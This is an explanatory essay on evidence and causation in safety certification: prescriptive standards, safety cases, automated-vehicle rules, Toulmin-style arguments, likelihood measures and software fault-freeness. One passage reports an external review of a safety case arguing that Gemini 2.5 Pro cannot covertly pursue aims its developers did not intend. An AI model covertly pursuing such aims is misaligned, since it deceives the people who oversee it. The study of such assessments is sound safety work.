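# Notions of evidence and causation in safety certification arguments

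## Certification, safety cases and the two questions they raise

Safety certification is a formal decision, by a public authority or an independent assessor, that a system may enter service for a stated purpose. Airliners, railway signals, nuclear plants and some medical devices need such a decision before anyone may use them, as do new types of car in Europe, Japan and India. The certifier usually does not help build the system and learns about it from documents such as test reports, analyses of possible failures and records of how the engineers worked. These documents cannot prove that the system will never hurt anyone, so the certifier decides whether they give good enough reason to believe that it is acceptably safe in the conditions for which the applicant wants to use it. That reasoning depends on a notion of evidence, because past observations have to support a claim about the future,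 and on a notion of causation, because a system is dangerous only through the harm it can cause.

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes how a new airliner is certified. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), after consulting the manufacturer, sets the "certification basis", which consists of the regulations that apply and any special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes a "means of compliance", a plan for showing that the aircraft meets them. The US regulation on aircraft systems is less than a page long. In essence, it requires that no single failure have catastrophic consequences, and that catastrophic failures be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. The regulation does not mention software, so somebody still has to decide what would show that a flight-control program satisfies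 it.

Some regimes have no decision of this kind before sale. American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator intervenes later if something goes wrong. As *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out, this changes the stage at which weak evidence does harm. The risk lies in the pre-sale tests and dossiers under European type approval, and in reports on vehicles already in use under American self-certification.

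### Checking compliance and judging an argument

The older way to certify a system is to check it against a prescriptive standard. Early safety laws often required the remedy for the last accident. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Britain then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam, a rule an inspector could enforce by counting them. Boilers had a similar history. According to figures that Rushby cites, British boiler explosions killed 636 people between 1866 and 1875 but 185 between 1886 and 1895, although working pressures had risen sharply. Contemporaries attributed the improvement to better design, operation and technology.

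Modern standards are less crude. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, leaves the choice of methods fairly open but lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, including reviews, tests and documents that trace each requirement to code. The certifier checks that the manufacturer has met them. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements that the software correctly implemented.

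The alternative is to judge a safety case. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that the case is meant to establish, and the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Evidence is an observation, result or record cited in support of a claim, though philosophers and engineers disagree about what makes something evidence. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claims.

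A standard mostly lists the evidence to produce, without stating the committee's argument for requiring it. DO-178C, for instance, includes an objective that the software's high-level requirements be verifiable, but verifiable requirements can still be incorrect. Rushby infers that meeting the objective raises confidence in a different check, which compares the requirements with what the aircraft needs, since reviewers cannot do that check properly on vague requirements. This is plausible, but he had to work it out for himself. The omission matters in practice because DO-178C permits "alternative methods" if the applicant can explain why they meet the safety objectives, and it is hard to show that a new method serves the same purpose as an old one when nobody has written down that purpose.

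Britain began to move away from prescription in the 1970s for reasons like these. A government committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972 that the country had too much safety law, that regulators could not keep it up to date, and that its bulk led people at work to think of safety as obeying other people's rules. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 gave employers a general duty to protect people so far as was reasonably practicable, and left much of the detail to them. Regulations made in 1984 required operators of major chemical sites to submit written safety reports. In 1988 fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore installation have a safety case, and this requirement became law in 1992.

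Aviation had the same problem with compliance. According to a history of the DO-178 guidelines that Rushby quotes, people who used the 1985 version took its diagrams literally, refused any development process other than the traditional one, and produced only the documents that the text called "required". Few understood why the requirements existed. People still disagree about whether a written argument solves this problem or only gives them a longer document to fill in.

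British law requires a safety case, or an equivalent safety report, for offshore installations, nuclear sites, major chemical sites and, since the Building Safety Act of 2022, high-rise residential buildings. The Ministry of Defence requires one for military equipment, and the European standard EN 50129 requires one for electronic railway signalling. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration began asking makers of infusion pumps for safety cases in guidance issued in 2010. Airliner software is still certified mainly through compliance with DO-178C.

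### Faults, failures and machines that work as designed

A safety case is usually organised around hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its environment. For example, a car that does not slow down for a person in its path is in a hazardous state, and harm follows if the person cannot get out of the way.

Engineers describe one route into such a state with three terms that people often use interchangeably. A fault is a defect, such as a cracked solder joint in a camera. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. In this case, the camera's memory keeps an old image, so the computer still detects an empty road. A failure is the resulting departure from required behaviour, such as the car not braking. A fault can lie dormant for years without producing an error, and another part of the system can catch an error before it becomes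 a failure. Much of traditional safety engineering consists of interrupting this sequence.

Now suppose that the camera has no defect. The sun is low, glare washes out part of the image, and the software does not detect a pedestrian. The car drives on, even though every component meets its specification. This is a functional insufficiency, a limitation that makes a system behave dangerously in some conditions even though it works as designed. ISO 26262 is the international standard for malfunctions in road vehicles' electronics. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies. It is usually called SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality", and its term for a circumstance such as the low sun is "triggering condition".

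European law makes the same division. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval of fully automated vehicles, uses "functional safety" to mean the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions and "operational safety" to mean the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without any system fault. Its examples of such hazards include a missed detection, and elsewhere it mentions low sunlight glaring into cameras.

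The glare case arguably does involve a fault, in the specification, because somebody should have required the camera to cope with low sun. The airliner incidents that Rushby sets aside as faults of requirements look much the same. Classifying the problem this way does not make it easier to solve. An engineer can find a cracked joint by comparing the camera with its specification, but that comparison cannot reveal what the specification leaves out. A detector trained on examples cannot have a complete specification, because nobody can write down in full what a pedestrian looks like. This is why *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for self-driving cars and adds UL 4600, a standard built around a safety case.

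### What the law requires of automated vehicles

The European regulation combines the two ways of certifying. The manufacturer must submit a "safety concept", effectively a safety case, which describes the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk both with and without faults. Risk counts as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The approval authority makes spot checks to establish that the argumentation behind the concept is "understandable and logical" and that the plans for validating it are robust enough. The authority also runs tests on a track and on the road, some with simulated internal faults, and simulation may not replace the prescribed physical tests. The manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its organisation and procedures for managing safety over the vehicle's life, needs its own certificate, valid for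 at most three years.

The scope is limited to vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. Driverless vehicles have come to market under a small-series scheme that allows 1,500 registrations per type a year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible, but only for automated valet parking at no more than 30 km/h.

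The United Nations rules give the safety case a larger role. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, says the manufacturer must use a documented safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, reviewed by the authority, to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the drafts rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

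None of this is binding yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object to the text, which is to become Regulation No. 185. The text fails only if more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it can enter into force is the end of January 2027. The guidance on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to supply is also unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027.

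Countries without type approval, such as the United States, have a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation, which each may adopt or ignore. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), in which the American road-safety regulator invited comments on the draft, lists "a valid Safety Case" among its requirements. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. Federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and an argument that a risk is reasonable is neither. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that those standards do not explicitly address driverless vehicles.

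### A small argument

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Its "goals" are claims, its "strategies" explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and its "solutions" are the items of evidence at the bottom. Suppose a firm wants approval for a driverless shuttle between a hospital and its car park. In words, a much simplified diagram might run as follows.

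- Goal 1 (the top claim): the shuttle is acceptably safe on the hospital route, in daylight, at up to 25 km/h.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard in the hazard log. Assumption: the log is complete.
  - Goal 2: the shuttle does not drive on towards a person in its path.
    - Goal 2a: no single brake fault prevents it from stopping. Solution: a report of tests in which engineers disabled each brake circuit in turn and the shuttle stopped on the other.
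    - Goal 2b: low sun does not prevent it from detecting a person. Solution: a report of 400 runs towards a dummy on a test track in low sun, with no missed detection.
  - Goal 3: the doors do not open while the shuttle is moving. Solution: an inspection of the door lock and a test at full speed.

The report of the 400 runs is not enough by itself to establish how the shuttle will perform on the hospital road. The dummy stood upright on dry asphalt, while the hospital road is sometimes wet and some of the people on it are in wheelchairs. The firm may also have updated the software since the tests. Even if the track matched the road perfectly, 400 runs without a miss would not show how often the shuttle would miss someone in four million encounters. Somebody has to give a reason for inferring what will happen on the road from what happened on the track, and the certifier has to find that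 reason convincing.

Suppose that the certifier accepts every solution in the diagram. The shuttle then meets an object it cannot classify and stops, as its designers intended, but it is blocking the ambulance entrance. Goals 2 and 3 are still true, and a patient may die. How do we know that the hazards in the log are the ways the system can cause harm? The example is realistic, since the European tests have to confirm that a vehicle does not block the lane by making too many safety stops.

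This worry is easy to miss in the diagram, where it appears only as a short assumption that the log is complete. Rushby discusses a similar case, an argument that some part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them, which holds only if there are no other modes. He shows that such an assumption differs little in logic from any other subclaim, because the conclusion needs all of them to be true. The completeness of the log therefore needs support as much as the claims about the brakes do, but it is harder to see what could provide it, since no run on a test track shows that a list has nothing missing. The support has to come from an account of how the shuttle, the road and the people on it can together produce an injury, and from reasons to trust that account.

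A prescriptive standard also depends on answers to both questions. Its committee worked out those answers in advance for the systems it had in mind, and they may not hold for a new kind of machine.

The two questions are also connected. Whether the dummy was a good stand-in for a person depends on how glare makes the camera fail. If glare saturates the sensor, the angle of the sun matters a great deal and clothing hardly matters. If glare lowers the contrast between a person and the background, 400 runs with one dummy in one dark coat are weak evidence of how well the camera would detect a nurse in pale scrubs.

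## What counts as evidence in a safety argument

The shuttle's safety case cites a report of 400 test runs to show that low sun does not prevent the shuttle from detecting a person. The evidence here could be the test campaign, the fact that the detector never missed the dummy, or the engineers' report. *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass* (Graydon and Holloway, 2015) points out that the word seems to cover all of these: processes for finding something out, the information that results, and documents. Few of the widely cited works on safety cases define evidence, although the usual definitions of a safety case make it the basis of the argument.

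The ambiguity matters when something goes wrong with only one of the three. The engineers may have run the tests well but filed the report of an earlier campaign by mistake, or they may have written a faultless report of tests that were flawed because the dummy stood in the shade. *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (Sun and Kelly, 2012) separates the source data from what it calls evidence assertions, the minimal statements that one can draw from the data. For the shuttle, such a statement might be that the detector reported the dummy in all 400 runs. Concluding from this that the detector works in low sun requires an argument, because that is a much stronger claim.

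In *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) give the example of a rock lying on the floor beyond a broken window. The rock is evidence that a rock broke the window, unless it was there before the window broke. If we want to know what scratched the floor, the same rock is evidence for something else. So a fact is evidence only for a particular conclusion, given certain background beliefs, and it works as a premise in an argument for that conclusion. McCardel et al. would like to drop the word "evidence", because calling a fact "evidence" suggests that the fact is true and that the conclusion follows from it.

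### An argument that could always go on

If evidence is a premise, a reviewer can ask for the argument behind it. The claim that the detector missed nobody in 400 runs relies on a logging program that recorded each detection, and the claim that the logging program works relies on tests that engineers ran using another program. Graydon and Holloway point out that further argument could replace any item of evidence. The firm could also have shortened the argument by citing the report directly in support of the top claim, so the report itself does not determine where the argument ends and the evidence begins.

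*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the standard method for building a GSN diagram. The engineer states a claim, clarifies its terms, chooses a strategy and breaks the claim into smaller ones, then repeats these steps until evidence can support every remaining claim directly. To know when to stop, the engineer must already know which claims evidence can support directly, because the method does not determine this.

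Hawkins traces all the notations for safety arguments to a model that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in the 1950s. In *The Uses of Argument*, Toulmin says that a person who makes a claim may face two challenges. The first is "What have you got to go on?", and the answer consists of data. The second is "How do you get there?", and answering it takes a warrant rather than more data. A warrant is a general statement that justifies the step from that kind of data to that kind of claim. In one of his examples, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that he was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Toulmin adds backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "presumably", and rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which the claim would fail.

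In this scheme, the 400 runs are the data, and the warrant is that a detector that finds a dummy on the track in low sun will also find a person on the hospital road in low sun. The wheelchairs and the wet asphalt are possible rebuttals. The scheme is useful here because it shows that another 400 runs on the same track would add data but would not test the warrant.

If a reviewer disputes the data, Toulmin's answer is that a "preliminary argument" must first settle the matter, much as a geometer proves a lemma. He then sets this complication aside, which was reasonable because he wanted to display the parts of a single argument. A safety case, however, consists largely of these preliminary arguments, because the data for each step are the claims of the step below. His model shows what role a statement plays within one step, but it does not identify the last step. He does write that the data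 people cite depend on the warrants they are prepared to work with in their field, which suggests that each field has to choose its own stopping point.

McCardel and colleagues complain that no field has an agreed use of the word "evidence", but allow that a single legal system may be an exception. They cite the common standard by which American federal courts decide what to admit. Under those rules, a party can submit a certified copy of a public record without calling a witness to swear that it is genuine. Courts assume that the clerk copied it correctly unless the other side finds a reason to object. Graydon and Holloway describe this as a practical epistemology specific to its domain. They set out goals for a similar one in safety engineering and propose both a model of how a safety argument should cite evidence and a matching extension of GSN.

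Some convention of this kind seems unavoidable, and engineers already use several. For example, they normally accept a calibration certificate from an accredited laboratory without further argument about whether the thermometer reads correctly. Still, the legal convention works partly because an opposing lawyer has good reason to look for forged records. In certification, the applicant usually writes the whole argument, and the certifier has limited time to look for flaws. Conventions also develop from long experience with a type of evidence, which engineers have with thermometers but not with simulated pedestrians.

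McCardel and colleagues offer a partial substitute for the opposing lawyer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. State the supposed evidence as a proposition.
2. State the conclusion as a proposition.
3. Imagine a smart, well-informed opponent who accepts the evidence but rejects the conclusion, and write down the background beliefs that this opponent would have to deny.
4. Put all of it into one argument, with a qualifier such as "likely" in front of the conclusion.

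They apply this to an aircraft hazard assessment, which a manufacturer might cite to show that it has identified the hazards. The opponent could object that the team was inexperienced, that the design changed after the assessment, or that the crew will not react as the analysts assumed. The manufacturer then has to state the opposite of each objection as an explicit premise. The procedure would improve the shuttle's safety case, where the completeness of the hazard log is assumed without support. But it ends when the engineer can't imagine any more objections, so it will miss the ambulance entrance if the engineer has never thought about it.

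### Relevance, trustworthy production and discrimination

Wherever a safety argument stops offering further support, the certifier has to judge the evidence it rests on. Evidence can be weak in three ways, each needing a different fix. It may be irrelevant to the claim, as when 400 test runs used software that the firm has since replaced. It may come from an unreliable source, such as a logging program that drops records. Or it may be a result that an unsafe system would also have produced.

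Engineers have developed good methods for the first two problems. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, use the example of showing that a program never delivers its output late. An analysis of the longest time the program can take is direct evidence, because it concerns the required property itself. Records showing that the analysts were competent and examined the version actually delivered are backing evidence, because they show that the direct evidence is sound. They also consider how much of the claim each item of evidence covers. If a program depends on four resources and an analysis covers two of them, its coverage is half. Two such analyses may not add up to full coverage, since both may cover the same two resources. Hawkins recommends keeping the argument about the hazards separate from arguments about the quality of the evidence, because readers lose track of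 the hazards when authors mix the two.

An item can pass all these checks and still be almost useless as evidence. Suppose an honest inspector confirms that the shuttle firm has a written test plan. The plan is relevant to safety, but almost every firm has one, including firms whose vehicles are dangerous. To judge how strong this evidence is, we have to ask how often we would find a test plan if the shuttle were unsafe.

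### The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, make this question central to their framework for safety cases and similar arguments. Let *h* be the hypothesis that the system is safe in the respect that the claim concerns, and let *e* be the observed result. P(e|h) is the probability of seeing that result if the system is safe, and P(e|not h) is the probability of seeing it if the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking in terms of a measure named after the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

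[P(e|h) − P(e|not h)] / [P(e|h) + P(e|not h)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the result supports the claim, a negative value means it counts against the claim, and zero means the result is equally likely whether or not the claim is true.

If safe systems pass a test with probability 0.99 and unsafe systems pass it with probability 0.90, a pass scores (0.99 − 0.90) / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 0.05. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 and 0.05, a pass scores 0.90 / 1.00, or 0.90. A manufacturer may well prefer the first test because a good product almost never fails it, but a pass is very weak evidence of safety. Unsafe systems fail the first test ten times as often as safe ones, however, so a failure scores about −0.82. It can therefore make sense to run this test but give the applicant almost no credit for passing it.

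The probability that a system is safe, given a test result, does not measure how strongly the result supports safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that this probability may be high only because it was high before the test. If an assessor is already 95% confident in the system, a pass on the first test raises that confidence only to about 95.4%. An assessor who starts at 10% and sees a pass on the second test ends at about 68%, which is far too low for certification, although the second test provides much stronger evidence.

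The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is closely related to an older one by I. J. Good, who measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the ratio P(e|h) / P(e|not h). If we call this ratio *r*, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure equals (r − 1) / (r + 1), so the two measures always rank items of evidence in the same order. The ratio is 1.1 for a pass on the first test and 19 for a pass on the second. Ratios multiply if the results are independent, so it would take 31 independent passes on the first test to match a single pass on the second. If the passes all depend on the same dummy in the same dark coat, 31 may not be enough, because the results are not independent.

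A doubtful source also lowers the score. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the report of the second test is worthless and would have recorded a pass whatever happened. The probability of a reported pass is then 0.96 for a safe system and 0.24 for an unsafe one, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.60. An irrelevant result is the extreme case, because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. In principle, then, discrimination already includes relevance and trustworthiness. Checking them separately is still useful, because the firm can fix a bad logging program without redesigning the test.

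Swapping *h* and not *h* changes the measure's sign but not its size. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) proposes using the measure experimentally for self-driving vehicles, and describes this symmetry as useful because it makes the assessor consider both possibilities. People building a case for their own product tend to consider only one.

### Where the probabilities would come from

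The figures in these examples are invented. To measure the real ones, an engineer would have to run the test on many systems already known to be safe or unsafe. This is feasible for some components. The shuttle firm could degrade its detector in a hundred ways and count how many of the degraded versions still pass. But the count would cover only the defects that the engineers thought of inserting, and the dangerous ones may be different.

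The probabilities usually have to come from expert judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby defend using likelihoods by arguing that it is easier to estimate the probability of an observation given a claim about the world than the probability of the claim given the observation. They add that likelihoods have a more "causal" flavour, since we think of the claimed property as causing the evidence. This seems right for P(e|h), but it is much less helpful for P(e|not h), because a system can be unsafe in many ways.

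The 400 clean runs are either excellent evidence of safety or almost none, depending on the miss rate the assessor assumes for an unsafe shuttle. A safe shuttle would almost certainly complete them without a miss, so P(e|h) is close to 1. Suppose the runs are independent. If an unsafe shuttle misses one person in 50, the probability of 400 clean runs is about 0.0003, and the measure is nearly 1. If it misses one person in 10,000, which may still be far too many for a hospital road, the probability is 0.96 and the measure is 0.02.

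Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer to use grades such as low, medium and high in the formula rather than numbers. In their example, a firm needs to show that its test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether an outcome is correct, is sound. The firm's evidence is that it thoroughly validated the oracle on the previous version of the system. Asking whether the requirements have changed since then is clearly useful, and it doesn't require a number. They have changed slightly, and the old validation provides no evidence about the new requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that without more information the measure is zero. That is too harsh, because an oracle can also be wrong about the unchanged requirements, and the validation would probably have exposed some of those mistakes.

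McCardel and colleagues are more sceptical and advise readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence, including one proposal's values between 0 and 100 for each item. They borrow the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real decisions as if they took place at a roulette table, where all the odds are known.

A recent attempt to apply the method supports the cautious view. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The evidence consisted mainly of tests the model had failed. For each claim, two reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Although the team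 included one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, it reported verbal grades instead of point estimates because the likelihoods were "highly subjective" and the items of evidence overlapped. The results gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show the relevant abilities on these tests, and weak support to the claim that it lacks them in actual use. The reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

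This complicates one proposed solution to the regress. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, suggests accepting an item as a premise once its credibility crosses some threshold, and then applying ordinary logic. The proposal at least bases the stopping point on the strength of the evidence instead of its format. But if experts can grade an item only as moderate or weak, the threshold is also a matter of judgement, and two competent assessors may stop in different places.

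### What engineers cite in practice

Weaver and colleagues observe that developers of safety-critical software mostly justify it by appealing to a standard, supported by test results and similar evidence. In their view, a complete argument needs evidence that the safety requirements cover every hazard the software can contribute to, that the software meets those requirements, and that the developers tracked them through every stage of development.

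Machine learning has since prompted new lists. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into seven categories: empirical, comparative, risk-based, expert-derived, formal, operational and mechanistic. Such a list can remind an engineer of a type of evidence missing from a case, but it cannot establish how much an item is worth. Both of the invented tests above would count as empirical evidence, yet a pass on one of them is worth almost nothing. Compliance with a standard is a record of how engineers worked, so it supports a claim about the machine only if that way of working tends to produce safer machines.

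## Evidence from the development process and from proof

Two of the most influential standards for safety-critical software are DO-178C, for airliners, and IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in industry generally. Both grade software by the harm its failure could do and require more work for higher grades.

### Grades of criticality

Until the late 1970s, according to a history that Rushby draws on, engineers assessed aircraft software by statistical testing, as they did mechanical and analogue parts. This made less sense as programs grew more complex. Programs don't wear out as a pump does, so a software failure comes from a design mistake that was there from the start. The first DO-178, published in 1982, set out best practice for avoiding such mistakes.

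Under DO-178C, the manufacturer first works out what would happen if each program failed. Software is Level A if its failure could kill many people and Level E if its failure would not affect safety. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) count 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

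Under IEC 61508, engineers first analyse hazards, then define safety functions that reduce the risk, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. They assign each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Graydon explains in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that, depending on the SIL, the standard may advise against a development activity, take no position on it, recommend it or "highly recommend" it. Developers who skip a highly recommended activity have to justify this to the assessor. SIL 4 also corresponds to a rate of between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per operating hour, or at most about one in 11,000 years of continuous running.

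A SIL is therefore both a target and a list of required work. Graydon notes that it can express the confidence that a function needs, and can also indicate roughly how much confidence the evidence provides. These two meanings are easy to confuse. When a function needs SIL 4, developers apply the methods for SIL 4, and people then call the result SIL 4 software, even though using those methods does not show that it fails less than once in 11,000 years.

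### From careful work to rare failure

The targets in aviation are just as strict. Rushby (2006), in *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?*, derives them from the example of a fleet that will fly 10⁷ hours in its lifetime and should not lose a single aircraft. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically, then each type of failure is allowed a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. (This limit is slightly too loose, because the expected number of losses would be one if every type of failure occurred at its maximum rate.) Rushby estimates that statistical testing can support a claim of about 10⁻⁴ at best.

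The inference from the development process has to fill this gap. Its first step is that the software has few faults because engineers built it in the prescribed way, and its second is that the software rarely fails because it has few faults. The second step is weaker than it looks, because a program with one fault that appears on every landing is far more dangerous than a program with fifty faults that appear only in freak conditions. The first step is an empirical claim about engineering methods. Rushby calls certification that leaves this claim unstated "implicit" and summarises the attitude behind it as "we'll show how hard we've tried".

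In *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez study arguments that a development process complied with a standard. They acknowledge that such arguments cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. Their remedy is software that compares a process plan with the standard's requirements and reports what is missing. In a plan for spacecraft software, for example, it can detect that nobody has recorded the designer's skills. This is useful for showing compliance, but it does not show whether designers with those skills write safer software.

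### The record of certified aircraft software

The usual defence of DO-178C is the clean record of airliner software. By 2014, the Airbus A320 family alone had made more than 62 million flights. This record should count as some evidence for the prescribed methods, because if they regularly let dangerous faults through, someone would probably have noticed.

However, the record looks better than it otherwise would because it excludes incidents caused by faulty requirements. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 had a fuel emergency. Its two fuel-monitoring computers compared their condition so that the healthier one could control the outputs. Both had detected faults, and the comparison selected the one that could no longer send any outputs. The backup systems did not take over because the computers indicated that they had not both failed. Rushby used this incident in 2006 to question whether the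 implicit approach works. If the code correctly implemented a bad selection rule, the incident counts against the requirements, not the software. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility within a project, but it leaves a risk to passengers out of the software's record.

The good record also has other possible explanations. Backup systems and pilots can each stop a software fault from causing an accident. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and reuse what has worked. The firms that write this software are experienced and might have written good software without the guideline. Their competence could then be a confounder, a common cause that makes compliance and reliability occur together even if neither affects the other. To rule this out, we would want to compare certified airliners with airliners whose equally good engineers had ignored the guideline, but no regulator would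 allow the second group to fly.

Comparing the levels within DO-178C doesn't help much either, since Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. We also can't judge the objectives by how many faults they uncover. Rushby and colleagues point out that nobody expects the final assurance work on critical software to find any faults, and that finding some would cast serious doubt on the development process.

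So the record supports the combination of objectives, experienced firms, cautious designs and pilots, but doesn't show how much each contributes. In 2006, Rushby saw little evidence about which prescribed methods are effective, or that doing more of them is better. By 2015, he considered the practices "undeniably effective" but added that "we do not really know why". Not knowing how much each part contributes matters most when one of them changes. If the firm behind the hospital shuttle followed DO-178C exactly, it would still lack the pilots and the decades of experience with similar vehicles.

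### The probability that software has no faults

Rushby and colleagues propose that process evidence raises the probability that the software is fault-free, meaning that it has no faults that could cause a failure of the severity in question. More assurance work may lead to fewer faults and so a lower failure rate, but nobody knows how to convert a number of faults into a rate, except that software with no faults never fails.

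Let a demand be an occasion on which the software has to work, such as a flight. Then:

P(failure in n demands) ≤ P(not fault-free) × P(failure in n demands | faults)

The formula has no term for fault-free software because such software cannot fail. The two sides are equal if the assessor knows the probabilities exactly. The inequality applies when the assessor can defend only an upper limit on the chance that the software has faults.

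Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a flight-control program is fault-free, and suppose that a faulty program would fail on one flight in a million. Over the first 10,000 flights, a faulty program would have about a 1% chance of failing, so the overall probability of a failure is about 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Over 100 million flights, a faulty program would almost certainly fail, but the overall probability of a failure is still only about 1%, because the program has a 99% chance of being fault-free.

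A program known to fail on average once in 100 million flights has the same average probability of failure per flight as the first program, 10⁻⁸, but it has a 63% chance of failing at some point in 100 million flights. An assessor who considers only the average rate will miss this difference, even though the regulation is concerned with whether a catastrophe will ever happen to the aircraft type. The theory's main attraction is that it can support a claim about the whole life of a fleet without requiring anyone to demonstrate a tiny failure rate.

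Certifiers will also want some protection in case the program does have faults. Previous flights without a failure can provide it, but there may be only about 1,000 test flights before certification, compared with 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights over the life of the type. Rushby and colleagues suggest a form of "bootstrapping", in which the initial decision concerns only the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that record is evidence for flying a larger fleet over the next six months, and so on. This seems a fair description of how confidence in a new airliner grows. But a type certificate does not lapse after six months, so the scheme depends on regulators who watch the early record closely and are willing to ground the aircraft.

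The source of a figure like 99% is much less clear. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 programs that had met a given group of objectives and to estimate how many would ever fail because of the relevant kind of flaw. They also suggest counting the programs in service that have never failed in that way. They accept that both methods have weaknesses, and these are serious. In an exercise that Graydon describes, twelve experts estimated the failure probability of a sample system and revised their estimates after hearing one another's reasons. Three still gave it a very high failure rate, and the averages of the others seemed to spread over two or three orders of magnitude. Counting would require about 300 comparable programs with no failures to give 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 is faulty, and it would still miss faults that had not yet caused a failure.

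The estimated probability that software is fault-free also has to account for faults in its requirements. The objectives of DO-178C mostly concern whether the code meets its requirements, so they provide little evidence that the requirements themselves are right, and the airliner record suggests that the problems lie in the requirements. If an aircraft depends on ten critical programs, each with an independent 99% chance of being fault-free, the chance that at least one has a fault is nearly 10%. The theory is an improvement because it makes the missing step explicit, but that step depends on a probability that nobody has measured well.

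### What a formal proof proves

A formal proof is more direct evidence that a program is fault-free. Engineers describe the program with a mathematical model and write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. They then prove that the model satisfies the specification for every input it covers, whereas a test shows only what happened for the inputs that someone tried. A program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI system writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker will reject it.

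If a proof applies to the delivered program, the certifier also has less reason to ask whether the developers followed the prescribed process. DO-178C has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011. But proofs used to be so laborious that, according to the computer scientist Autexier, people used formal methods only where a standard required them, as at the higher SILs of IEC 61508, or where failure would be extremely expensive.

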